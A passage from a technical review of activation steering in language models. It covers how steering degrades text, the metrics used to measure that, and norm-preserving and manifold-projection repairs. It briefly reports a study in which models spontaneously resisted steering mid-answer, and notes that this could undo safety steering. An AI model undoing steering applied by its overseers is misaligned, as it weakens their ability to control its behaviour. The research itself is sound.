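This could distort a steering vector. Suppose a vector of norm 5 has a component of 4 along a direction with response −1 and a component of 3 along a direction with response 0.5. The next layer removes the first component and increases the second to 4.5. The vector is almost as long as before but has turned by 53 degrees. As long as the linear approximation holds, a larger α doesn't prevent this, because the layer removes the first component whatever its size.

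The approximation eventually fails. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction begins to weaken once the previous layer's addition is more than twice its normal size. They suggest this may be one reason steering often needs very large strengths. But they amplified the layer's own output rather than adding mean vectors, so applying their result to steering is a plausible extension. They also found no cancellation in GPT-2, where researchers first saw plateaus, so cancellation can't be the only mechanism of correction.

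A network can also correct itself over the course of a whole answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself and started again while the steering was still active. In one case, it began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation.

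Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 answers, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers generated without steering contained a restart. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text incoherent.

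The model may have been reacting to the off-topic words it had already written, with no access to the change in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 internal components that respond differently when an answer doesn't match its question, even without steering. Switching them off reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. This is consistent with a reaction to the text, but it leaves most of the recoveries unexplained. Whatever the cause, the same behaviour could undo steering applied for a good reason, such as safety.

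### Displacements that a model can report

A network may retain information about a displacement even when it still answers correctly. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) showed eight models two sentences, disturbed the activations of one, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. The disturbance was either random noise added to the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, or dropout, which sets random entries to zero and enlarges the rest. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model chose correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

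Fornasiere and colleagues checked whether the disturbance drew the models towards the affected sentence whatever the question, by asking simple questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model could locate the disturbance over a range of strengths at which it still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly.

The models were also asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest disturbances, most answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for noise. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well, and Olmo rarely answered yes even though it could locate the disturbance accurately.

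Fornasiere and colleagues used random noise instead of steering vectors because a steering vector can make a model mention the concept it represents, which is easily mistaken for detecting the vector. Their results therefore don't show that models can detect mean vectors. They still show that a correct answer to an easy question is weak evidence that a network's activations are natural, because the network can answer correctly while a displacement remains detectable.

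## How much does steering damage the text, and is leaving the natural distribution the cause?

Weak steering often does little visible damage to the text, but strong steering can make it useless. The strength at which the damage becomes serious depends on the model, the vector and how damage is measured. Unnatural activations are a plausible cause, but most of the evidence for this fits at least one other explanation about as well.

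### What goes wrong, and how researchers measure it

As steering strength increases, a model tends to repeat itself, write ungrammatically and stray from the question. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, illustrate this with a request for a restaurant review. Their incoherent example is "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", and their off-topic one is a Python script for collecting restaurant data. Accuracy on unrelated tests can also fall, and no single measure captures all of these problems.

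Researchers use perplexity in two ways. In the first, the steered model predicts ordinary text, as in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests on Wikipedia. This measures how much steering disturbs the predictions, but it misses how one mistake can lead to the next when the model continues its own text. In the second, the steered model writes a text and a language model scores it. Broken grammar raises the perplexity, but repetition lowers it. For example, if a text repeats a ten-token phrase ten times, and each token has a probability of 1/20 in the first copy and 0.95 in the later ones, the perplexity is about 1.4, far below that of ordinary prose.

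A repetition rate detects this case. One version counts the word pairs that have already occurred in the text. "The cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" contains eight word pairs, and five of them are repeats. But a text whose words don't fit together would get a perfect score if no word was repeated.

A language model can also act as a judge, rating each answer's grammar, relevance and expression of the concept. It can detect problems that simple counts miss, though one quality may influence its rating of another. A low combined rating doesn't necessarily mean the text is damaged. In AxBench, a steering benchmark that Xu and colleagues use, the judge rates concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, scored only 0.50 because its undamaged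 text mostly didn't express the concept.

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning test whether a steered model can still do tasks unrelated to the steering. But a multiple-choice question may need only a one-token answer, so a model could pass and still be unable to finish a paragraph. It could also fail for a harmless reason, such as giving the right answer in the wrong format.

All of these scores can also change because the steering worked. For example, a poem usually has a higher perplexity than a news report, even when the poem is well written. The unsteered model would often be a fairer baseline if it were prompted to produce the same trait.

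### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues varied the steering strength at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathy and power-seeking, plus ten concepts from AxBench. They compared differences of means with trained steering vectors and with two kinds of weight change, which also alter the activation by an amount that a multiplier can scale.

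Each question came with two written answers, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)].

Preference measures which answer the model favours. Utility is supposed to measure whether the model can still produce a sensible answer of either kind.

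As the strength increased, preference typically rose in a straight line, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. Utility was generally highest near zero strength, declined in both directions, and eventually levelled off. The curves looked much the same for steering vectors and weight changes.

The utility formula is narrower than its name suggests, because it counts only two particular answers. A twenty-token answer with a probability of 1/2 per token has a total probability of about one in a million, so in practice utility follows the likelier of the two answers. A steered model that switched to an equally good third answer would lose utility without writing anything worse. (When the answers differ in length, the researchers may average the loss over tokens instead. Each answer then contributes the reciprocal of its perplexity.)

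### A curve for the loss of validity

Xu and colleagues explain these results by assuming that activations from text the model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional set, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from this set. They call this reliability "validity" and put it on a scale from 0 to 1. They also assume that stronger steering lowers validity on average, and that this loss is the main cause of damage to the text.

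For a steering strength m, their formula for the average validity is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p).

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation crosses the natural set, L determines how far it can go before validity falls much, and p determines how quickly validity falls after that. Positive and negative strengths have separate values for all three. The two curves to fit are then

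utility = β · D(m) + b

preference = (αm + β′) · D(m) + b′.

Preference includes an extra term, αm, because steering also moves the activation along the concept direction. At low strengths, D(m) is close to 1 and preference grows in proportion to m. At higher strengths, the loss of validity offsets this gain.

The curves fit well. For differences of means, R², the share of the variation that a curve reproduces, was 0.95 to 0.99 for preference and 0.97 to 0.99 for utility. The lowest value for any method was 0.83. On separate test questions, most values were again above 0.95, with one as low as 0.70, but the researchers fitted new curves to those questions and didn't check whether the original curves could predict the results.

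The utility formula has eight adjustable numbers and the data form a smooth hump, so a good fit supports the shape of the curve but is weak evidence about the cause. The horizontal axis is steering strength. Xu and colleagues never measured how far the activations were from natural ones, so the link between distance and damage remains an assumption.

Simple geometry gives the same curve without assuming a natural set. Adding a perpendicular vector v to an activation h and normalising the result leaves 1/√(1 + r²) of the original content. Setting m₀ = 0, p = 1/2 and L = ‖h‖²/‖v‖² in the formula for D(m) gives the same expression, because m²/L is then r². "Validity" could therefore be the share of the original content that survives. The term αm · D(m) becomes proportional to r/√(1 + r²), which is the concept score after steering. This score rises in a straight line and then levels off, as the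 measured preference did.

Fitted exponents far from 1/2, or values of L that don't match the measured norms, would count against this simpler account. A high R² doesn't show which account is right.

Xu and colleagues found that a slight push in either direction can increase utility, and they suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the set of activations with the highest utility. But an unsteered activation from ordinary text is natural by definition, so if damage depended only on distance from natural activations, steering should hardly ever increase utility. The vector may simply have made one of the two written answers more likely.

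### The same method in different models

Results from two models may not carry over to others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. One sums the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and adds this sum, called a function vector, to the activation. The other takes an activation from a prompt with five examples, called a task vector, and substitutes it for the activation in a prompt with none.

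The eleven tasks included naming antonyms, forming the past tense, naming capitals and translating single words. For each combination of model and task, the researchers compared the steered accuracy with the same model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt. The table shows how many combinations reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
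| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

A function vector built from few heads can be short compared with the activation, so the researchers tried multipliers from 0.5 to 64. They also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024. With both searches, 52% of combinations reached 90%, up from 20%, but the best range of multipliers varied between models and somewhat between tasks.

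Even so, nearly a quarter of the combinations never reached half of the five-example accuracy. That estimate is generous to steering, because the search covers 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers, and the researchers kept the best result on only 50 word pairs. With so few pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of many settings will look better than it is.

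Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, such as their width, depth and number of attention heads, but found no clear pattern. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with task vectors. All seven models with at least 13 billion parameters worked reasonably well with task vectors.

These figures measure success at short tasks. If a strongly steered model gets a capital wrong, it might be producing nonsense, or it might be giving the same answer it would have given without the vector. We can't distinguish these cases from accuracy alone, so the study is better evidence that steering is unreliable than that it damages text.

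### Cases where the damage looked small

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to present several moral viewpoints on a question. One model writes six comments, each steered towards a different value, such as fairness or tradition, and another model combines them. In the default version, a simple classifier detects the value in the activations, and the method adds just enough of the steering vector to raise the classifier's confidence to a chosen level.

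The steered comments had a perplexity of 16.05, compared with 13.98 without steering. Zheng and colleagues describe the degradation as minimal, which is true on average. But perplexity averages over tokens, so mild damage throughout the text and serious damage in a few places can produce the same value. For example, the same rise would occur if 93% of the tokens were unaffected and the other 7% had a perplexity of 100.

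Their other measures show larger differences between the three ways of making the vectors.

| Vector | Average length | Repetition | Gibberish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the classifier (default) | 131.1 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Main direction among the differences | 103.6 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Difference of means | 43.1 | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The default version produced hardly any gibberish but the most repetition, which perplexity tends to overlook. Differences of means produced much more gibberish, and their comments were only a third as long. Part of the reason may be that the default version adapted the steering strength to each input, while differences of means used a fixed multiplier for each value. It's unclear how much of the repetition came from steering, because the comparison included no unsteered text.

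The damage hardly showed in the final answers. Zheng and colleagues counted how many of a question's relevant values the combined answer covered. When Llama-3-8B wrote the comments while steered with differences of means, about one in eight was gibberish, but the combined answers still covered slightly more values than the default did, whichever of the seven models combined them. The combining model could presumably ignore the gibberish, but that wouldn't help someone reading a steered model's output directly.

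Damage can also look small because researchers limit the steering strength. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) steered the music generator Ace-Step towards concepts such as piano, a faster tempo or female vocals. They set the maximum strength so that steering changed a track about as much as a different text prompt would. This gives the change a natural reference point, but it also excludes the strengths most likely to cause severe damage.

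Within this range, audio steered with differences of means got an average quality score of 6.79 from an automatic rater, whether the researchers added the differences at all 24 cross-attention layers (which bring in the text prompt) or only at the two that mattered most for musical concepts. Other methods scored between 6.69 and 6.80. Listeners also rated the lowest-scoring method poorly, so even noticeable damage lowered the automatic score by only about 0.1.

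Staniszewski and colleagues warn that steering too strongly can push activations off the natural manifold and reduce quality. They report that quality declined steadily as strength increased when they steered every layer, but not when they steered only the two selected layers. Steering only those two added more of the concept for the same amount of change to the track, while steering all the other layers often added none. The amount a track changes is therefore a poor guide to how much of the concept it gains.

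### Three rival explanations

According to the off-manifold explanation, steering makes text worse because later layers receive activations unlike those they learned to process. Networks do process natural and artificial activations differently, so this mechanism is possible. But adding a mean vector has at least three other effects, any of which could harm the text.

- The concept can crowd out other content. A model that receives less information about the question may drift off topic even if the activation is perfectly natural.
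- The vector can carry unrelated features that its examples share, such as their style. Strong steering amplifies these along with the concept.
- The added length can mute later layers, whose updates become a smaller share of a longer residual stream.

Several of these explanations could operate at once, but they predict different results in suitable comparisons. Each cell in the table shows how the damage should change if that explanation were the only one. The first row assumes that both vectors are perpendicular to the activation.

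| Change | Off-manifold | Crowding | Unrelated features | Muted layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the concept vector with a random one of equal norm | More damage | Same | Less damage | Same |
| Lengthen the steered activation, keeping its concept score | Same or more | Less damage | Same | More damage |
| Move it back among natural activations, keeping its norm and concept score | Less damage | Same | Same or less | Same |

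In the first row, a random vector should damage the text more if distance from the natural distribution is the cause, because natural activations vary little in most random directions. In the second row, a longer activation loses less of its original content to later updates.

### What the comparisons have shown

Random directions have mostly done less damage than steering directions. They did the least damage in Aparin and Gaintseva's rotations, and rotating GPT-2 Small's activations far towards them did little harm. This counts against distance from the natural activations as the main cause. It fits the explanation that steering does damage by changing unrelated features, unless later layers respond weakly to random directions.

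Zheng and colleagues also replaced their value vectors with random ones, and coverage fell sharply, for instance from 36% to 21% when Llama-2-7B both wrote and combined the comments. But coverage measures whether the comments expressed the values, not whether they were fluent, and there was no reason to expect random vectors to produce comments that expressed those values. The researchers say the random vectors had the same number of entries as the originals, which doesn't guarantee the same norm.

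Xu and colleagues tested trained vectors that steered Gemma better than the difference of means did. On AxBench, the difference of means gave a concept score of 1.16 out of 2 and a harmonic mean of 1.06 across concept, fluency and relevance. A vector trained to favour the concept while keeping both written answers probable scored 1.85 and 1.65. A harmonic mean that high requires mostly fluent and relevant text, so the choice of direction matters a good deal, and a strong effect on the concept doesn't have to ruin the output.

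Training might have removed unrelated features, or it might have found a direction that stays closer to natural activations. The two vectors may also have had different relative strengths, and most of the gap in the harmonic mean could come from the concept score. The gap therefore doesn't show that unrelated features were the problem.

The second comparison is evidence against muting, at least for moderate changes in length. At a fixed concept score, Aparin and Gaintseva's lengthened activations gave lower perplexity, whereas muted layers should have raised it. But the lengthening added at most 20% to the norm, so muting could still matter in strong steering.

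The most direct test of the off-manifold explanation would be to move steered activations back toward the natural distribution and see whether the text improves. Researchers have begun to try this with generative models trained on natural activations. If this repair also weakened the concept or restored some of the original content, better text would not show which explanation is right, because crowding predicts an improvement in both cases. The test therefore has to measure the concept score and the original content as well as text quality.

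Task vectors offer a rough test of whether leaving the natural distribution causes the damage, because a task vector is a real activation from a real prompt and so has a natural length and direction. Yet only 35% of the combinations that Da Silva and colleagues tested reached 90% of the five-example accuracy, even at the best layer. A natural activation can evidently fail when it is in the wrong place. Some of these failures probably occurred because a single activation didn't contain the whole task, not because adding it damaged the text.

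A simpler experiment could separate the effect of distance from the other possible causes of damage. Researchers could steer many tokens at the same r, choose those with the same starting concept score, and measure how far each steered activation lies from natural ones. Crowding and muting would then be about equal for all of them, and the vector would carry the same unrelated features. If the more distant activations still led to worse text, that would support the off-manifold explanation much more strongly than a fitted curve can.

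## Does restoring the original norm repair the damage?

Restoring the original norm does little to improve the text at moderate steering strengths and can make it worse at high ones. Several groups have nevertheless built steering methods based on restoring the norm.

The simplest repair is to add the mean vector and then scale the sum back to the old length:

h ← ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

Restoring the original norm changes only the activation's length and keeps the direction that addition produced. The next layer normalises its input anyway, so any benefit must come from later updates making up a larger share of the shorter residual stream.

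### Rotating instead of adding

Other methods turn the activation and never change its length. Let s be the mean vector scaled to length 1, θ the angle between h and s, and w the direction (also of length 1) of the part of h that is perpendicular to s. Turning h towards s then gives

h ← ‖h‖ · (cos φ · s + sin φ · w)

where φ is the new, smaller angle. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, set φ = (1 − t)θ, so t = 0 leaves the activation alone and t = 1 turns it all the way to s. A gate calculates t for each token and skips tokens that already point far enough towards s. In a variant that Aparin and Gaintseva use, φ = arccos γ, which gives every token the same concept score γ. Adding and rescaling also fits this formula, but φ then depends on how long αv is relative to h.

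Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate within a fixed plane instead. They calculate a difference of means at many points in the network and choose the one most similar to the others as the first direction, b₁. The main direction of variation among all the differences, minus its overlap with b₁, gives the second direction, b₂. If Ph is the part of h that lies in this plane, the method replaces it with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle ψ:

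h ← h − Ph + ‖Ph‖ · (b₁ cos ψ + b₂ sin ψ)

The part outside the plane doesn't change and the part inside keeps its length, so the total norm stays the same (*Selective Steering* (2026) gives a full proof). This is gentler than turning h towards s, because the part outside the plane keeps its full length, but it also limits the new concept score to cos ψ · ‖Ph‖/‖h‖. If the part in the plane is a fifth as long as the activation, the score can't exceed 0.2.

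Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation to the normalised copies that enter the attention and MLP layers, not to the residual stream. The layers don't normalise these inputs again, so adding a vector there would lengthen the input the layer uses. Preserving the norm therefore has a more direct effect there than in the stream.

An older method, from Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, starts with a reflection. They train a linear classifier with weights p to separate wanted activations, such as those on true answers, from unwanted ones. When it flags an activation as unwanted, they reflect it to the other side of the classifier's boundary:

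h′ = h − 2 · (p · h)/(p · p) · p

This flips the sign of the component along p and leaves the rest alone. A small trained network then predicts an angle γ₁ by which to turn h towards h′. With γ₂ as the angle between h and h′, the result is

h ← [sin γ₁ · h′ + sin(γ₂ − γ₁) · h] / sin γ₂

which again has the norm of h.

### What the rotation papers tested

These methods assume that concepts lie in the direction of an activation, and that natural norms within a layer are nearly constant, so an activation with a changed norm is abnormal. Pham and Nguyen base the second assumption on box plots of the norms in three models. The spread in each layer looks very narrow, but the plots have a logarithmic scale, on which a 15% difference takes up only 6% of the distance between 10 and 100.

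For the first part, Vu and Nguyen point to RMSNorm, which removes the activation's length before each layer. This is a weak argument for norm matching, because if length doesn't affect the layers, a changed norm does no direct harm that restoring it could repair.

Pham and Nguyen compared their method with ITI, which adds differences of means to the outputs of selected attention heads. On Wikipedia text, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a perplexity of 11.95 without steering and 11.96 with their method. With ITI, its perplexity was 17.05 at the recommended strength of 15 and about 4,300 at a strength of 50.

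However, their method edits only the activations that its classifier flags. Perplexity rose by less than 0.1%, which suggests that the method hardly changed the activations on ordinary text. This benefit comes from choosing when to steer, so an additive method would probably gain from it too. Preserving the norm also didn't produce the steering effect by itself. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with correct and incorrect answers, the full method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 29.6% to 51.8%, while the reflection alone, which also preserves the norm exactly, raised it only to 30.1%.

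You and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, and had two judge models rate free-form answers for truth and informativeness. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, adding a difference of means raised the share of true answers from 83.7% to 99.0% but lowered the share of informative answers from 88.9% to 68.6%. With rotation, 88.0% of answers were true and 88.4% were informative. They present this as a gain in generation quality, but their example of an answer under additive steering, "I have no comment," is fluent. The additive method seems to have made the model too cautious, and a lower strength might have avoided that.

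In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain addition raised this measure of quality, the product of the two rates, from 48.2% to 49.7%, although You et al. write that additive methods consistently lower it. Rotation raised it further, to 54.6%, but their rotation method also has a gate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) makes a closer comparison: a rotation at constant norm defended a model against harmful prompts more often than a matched additive update did. This result measures how well the steering worked, but not how much it damaged the text.

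Vu and Nguyen provide the clearest sign that keeping activations at their normal length isn't enough to keep a model coherent. When they rotated every activation, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at all angles, but two models with 3 billion parameters often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Although the prompts were in English, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced refusal phrases in random languages, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced them mainly in Chinese. Rotating only the activations with a positive component along b₁ made perplexity lower and more stable. Both versions preserve the norm, so the improvement must have come from steering fewer activations.

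### Six ways to steer the same activations

Aparin and Gaintseva ran a more controlled test in June 2026. They used the same direction for every method and varied only how they applied it.

| Operation | Keeps the norm | Same score for every token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a fixed vector | No | No |
| Add a fixed vector, then rescale | Yes | No |
| Rotate by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Add just enough to reach a set score | No | Yes |
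| Rotate to a set score | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate to a set score, then multiply by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

The last operation is

h ← β · ‖h‖ · (γ · s + √(1 − γ²) · w)

where γ sets the direction and β the length. For the first three operations, they tuned the strength until the average concept score matched the target.

They tested their seven models on TruthfulQA, on CivilComments for toxicity, and on SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment. Each direction was a difference of means over 256 pairs of completions. They steered every token position at three quarters of each model's depth and measured the wanted behaviour, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

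### Are concepts in the direction, and are norms constant?

To find out where the concepts lie, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers, or probes, on raw activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. Here is a selection of the accuracies:

| Model and dataset | Raw | Length 1 | Norm only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |
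| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SST-2 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CivilComments | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, IMDB | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |

Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

This isn't very surprising for Llama and Qwen. Their norms differ by only about 10%, so dividing by them barely changes the activations, and a probe should do about equally well with or without the division. Gemma is the better test, because its norms vary widely and the accuracies still match. The first part of the premise therefore holds, at least for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. But the probes show only that the norm doesn't carry these concepts, and it could still affect how well the model writes.

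The second part is less well supported. In a summary of their paper, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) report that the standard deviation of the norm is typically 10 to 15% of its average in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen, and much smaller only in the final layer. They conclude that activations don't lie on a sphere. The spread also depends on the text. At the steering layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 5% for the last token of biomedical questions and 13% for the last token of news articles. In Gemma, it ranged from 17% for biomedical questions to 88% for scientific papers.

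Whether a spread of 10 to 15% counts as nearly constant depends on the comparison, since it is about ten times the spread in length of a standard Gaussian vector with 4,096 entries. With that much variation, moderate steering doesn't produce an abnormal length. A perpendicular vector with r = 0.5 lengthens an activation by 12%, about one standard deviation, so there is little to repair. At r = 1 the increase is 41%, which is roughly three to four standard deviations in these models but less than one in Gemma.

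Norm matching doesn't strictly need norms to be constant across tokens, since it can restore each token's own norm. But that norm may not be the best one after the direction has changed.

### A longer activation did less damage

Aparin and Gaintseva answered this by varying β at a fixed concept score. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered value, averaged over runs. Strict norm matching corresponds to β = 1.0.

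| Concept score | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a score of 0.7, the longest activations had the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs. (Seven models, four datasets and two splits would make 56 runs, but there are 70 in the paper's table.) Compared with no steering, measures of the wanted behaviour improved by 3.5 percentage points with β = 1.0 and by 4.8 with β = 1.2, so the extra length didn't weaken the steering.

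This is good evidence that the original norm is not always best. The extra length reduced perplexity from 152 to 84 times its normal value, but the model is useless at either level, so this is not a practical recipe. Measured by log-perplexity, which adds up over tokens, the extra length undid only about 12% of the damage. A score of 0.7 was also too strong for the behaviour itself, which had improved by 6.7 points at a score of 0.5 and by 6.0 at 0.3.

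At a steering strength of 0.3, where steering had most of its effect and did tolerable damage, β made almost no difference to perplexity. At 0.1, keeping or slightly reducing the norm was best in 51 of the 70 runs. Norm matching is therefore mostly harmless at low strengths, but it doesn't repair much.

The averages also hide large differences between models. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at a score of 0.7, perplexity was 453 times normal with β = 1.0 and 282 times with β = 1.2. The largest value tested was 1.2, so larger values of β might have done better still.

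### What holding the norm costs

Geometry explains why the norm matters only at high scores. If an activation starts out perpendicular to the concept, rotating it to score γ at constant norm shrinks its perpendicular component to √(1 − γ²) of its original length. Plain addition leaves that component unchanged and lengthens the whole activation by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²). Both factors are close to 1 when γ is small.

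| Concept score | Rest of the activation, norm held | Total norm, plain addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | ×1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | ×1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | ×1.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | ×1.40 |

Adding just enough to reach a set score is therefore the same as rotating to that score with a larger β, about 1.4 at a score of 0.7. In the direct comparison, adding and rotating gave similar results at low scores. At high scores, adding gave much lower perplexity and generally higher MMLU accuracy, as the trend in β suggests.

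Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a fixed norm leaves too little room, or "representational capacity", for other information, but they don't test this separately.

The same experiment can be described equally well as shrinking every later update. Every layer and the final prediction step normalise their inputs, so making the stream 1.2 times as long changes only the size of later updates relative to the stream. Leaving the stream at its original length and multiplying every later update by 1/1.2, or 0.83, would give practically the same output.

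So the experiment can't distinguish between making room for the original content and reducing the influence of the later layers, and both effects could be present. The later layers may compute poor updates from a strongly rotated activation, in which case the text should improve when those updates count for less.

The choice of layer matters for the same reason. At three quarters of the depth, only a quarter of the layers remain. Steering in the middle of the network leaves more updates, so the length might matter more there. Aparin and Gaintseva describe the single layer, the narrow range of concepts and the single kind of direction as limitations.

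### Why did rescaling matter in only one comparison?

One pair of results in the paper is hard to reconcile. When Aparin and Gaintseva set the concept score for each token, restoring the norm made strong steering much more damaging. When they added one fixed vector to all tokens, restoring the norm made hardly any difference. (Their later summary says that it worsened the text in this case too, but the paper describes the results as very similar.)

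In both comparisons, the two methods produce activations that have the same direction but different lengths. The change in length should be similar too, because a fixed vector that gives an average score of 0.7 also lengthens a typical activation by roughly 1.4.

Aparin and Gaintseva emphasise that methods spread the concept score differently across tokens. This difference may explain why rotating by a fixed angle did much more damage at high scores than adding and rescaling, even though both preserve the norm. It doesn't explain why rescaling matters in only one comparison, because rescaling doesn't change any token's score.

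One possible explanation is the first token of the text, though the paper doesn't make this connection. In Llama and Qwen, this token is an attention sink, which means other tokens attend to it heavily whatever the text is about. Its activation is so long that adding a fixed vector barely turns it, whereas reaching a score of 0.7 means turning it by about 45 degrees.

If that disrupts the later attention layers, their updates will be worse for every token, and a longer stream will help by giving those updates less weight. A fixed vector leaves the first token almost intact, so the later updates remain sound and their exact weight matters less. Rotating by a fixed angle turns the first token too, and that method also did badly. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by leaving the first token unsteered and repeating both comparisons.

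### Safeguards that worked together

An experiment with random steering seems to favour norm matching. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) added the vector to each token with probability p to test whether steering has to act on every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering about half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. The direction came from a sparse autoencoder, not from a difference of mean activations.

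They combined all their steering methods with three safeguards:

- They rescaled each steered activation to its original norm.
- They clamped its component along the steering direction, which means they kept it within a fixed range.
- They applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens it has already used.

On part of the toxicity test with Gemma-2 2B, switching off all three safeguards raised the text's perplexity from about 30 to about 82 and roughly tripled its repetition.

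Eshraghi and colleagues didn't test rescaling alone, so their results don't show that it helped. The repetition penalty probably accounts for much of the drop in repetition, but it is less likely to have caused the drop in perplexity, since less repetitive text is usually harder to predict.

That leaves rescaling and clamping. Clamping limits the component that steering adds, so it may have worked partly by weakening the steering. Eshraghi and colleagues deny this, saying they applied the steering identically in both conditions, but for this comparison they plot only perplexity and repetition, not toxicity. They also describe applying the clamp after the rescaling, so whenever the clamp takes effect, the activation no longer has exactly its original norm.

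Gemma is also an awkward choice for this question because, if Gemma-2 2B resembles the 9B model that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, its natural norms vary so much that a moderate change in length would not be unusual. Measuring toxicity with one safeguard switched off at a time would show how much of the improvement came from restoring the norm.

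## Can a steered activation be moved back to the natural distribution?

Researchers can move a steered activation closer to natural ones, and one group found that this made strongly steered text more fluent while expressing the concept just as strongly. Unlike norm matching, this also changes the activation's direction, so it needs some model of which activations are natural.

### Projecting onto the main components

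The simplest model comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which natural activations vary most. The repair has three steps:

1. Collect many natural activations. Compute their mean μ and the k perpendicular directions with the largest variance, and put these directions in the columns of a matrix U.
2. Steer as usual, which gives h + αv.
3. Keep only the part of the result that lies along the k directions:

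h ← μ + UUᵀ(h + αv − μ)

In the earlier example, where anger and negativity had a correlation of 0.95, PCA finds one direction in which both rise together, with variance 1.95, and another in which one rises as the other falls, with variance 0.05. Adding 2.5 units of anger moved a calm text from (−1, −1) to the very unusual point (1.5, −1). Projecting that point onto the first direction gives (0.25, 0.25), which is ordinary. But the projection also removes half of the added anger, and the activation now represents a more negative text.

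The projection can't correct an unnatural combination of the directions it keeps. For example, PCA has to keep both directions of the plane containing the circle of weekdays, so the projection leaves a point at the circle's empty centre unchanged. Likewise, if v lies within the k directions, the projection leaves αv unchanged, however large α is. A limit on the distance from the mean would exclude the extreme cases, but not the centre of the circle.

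Projection also removes part of the token's own content. If the k directions account for 90% of the natural variance, even an unsteered activation loses, on average, 10% of its squared distance from the mean. Projecting only the added vector, which gives h + αUUᵀv, avoids this loss. This may still remove much of the concept, because a concept that contributes little to the variation in ordinary text can lie mostly outside the leading directions.

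### The Generative Latent Prior

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model, which can in principle learn clusters and curves as well as directions. The model, called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), works like an image diffusion model but generates activations.

They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, collected while the model read web text. They first standardised each entry to mean 0 and variance 1. Then they mixed each activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε at a random level t between 0 and 1:

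zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

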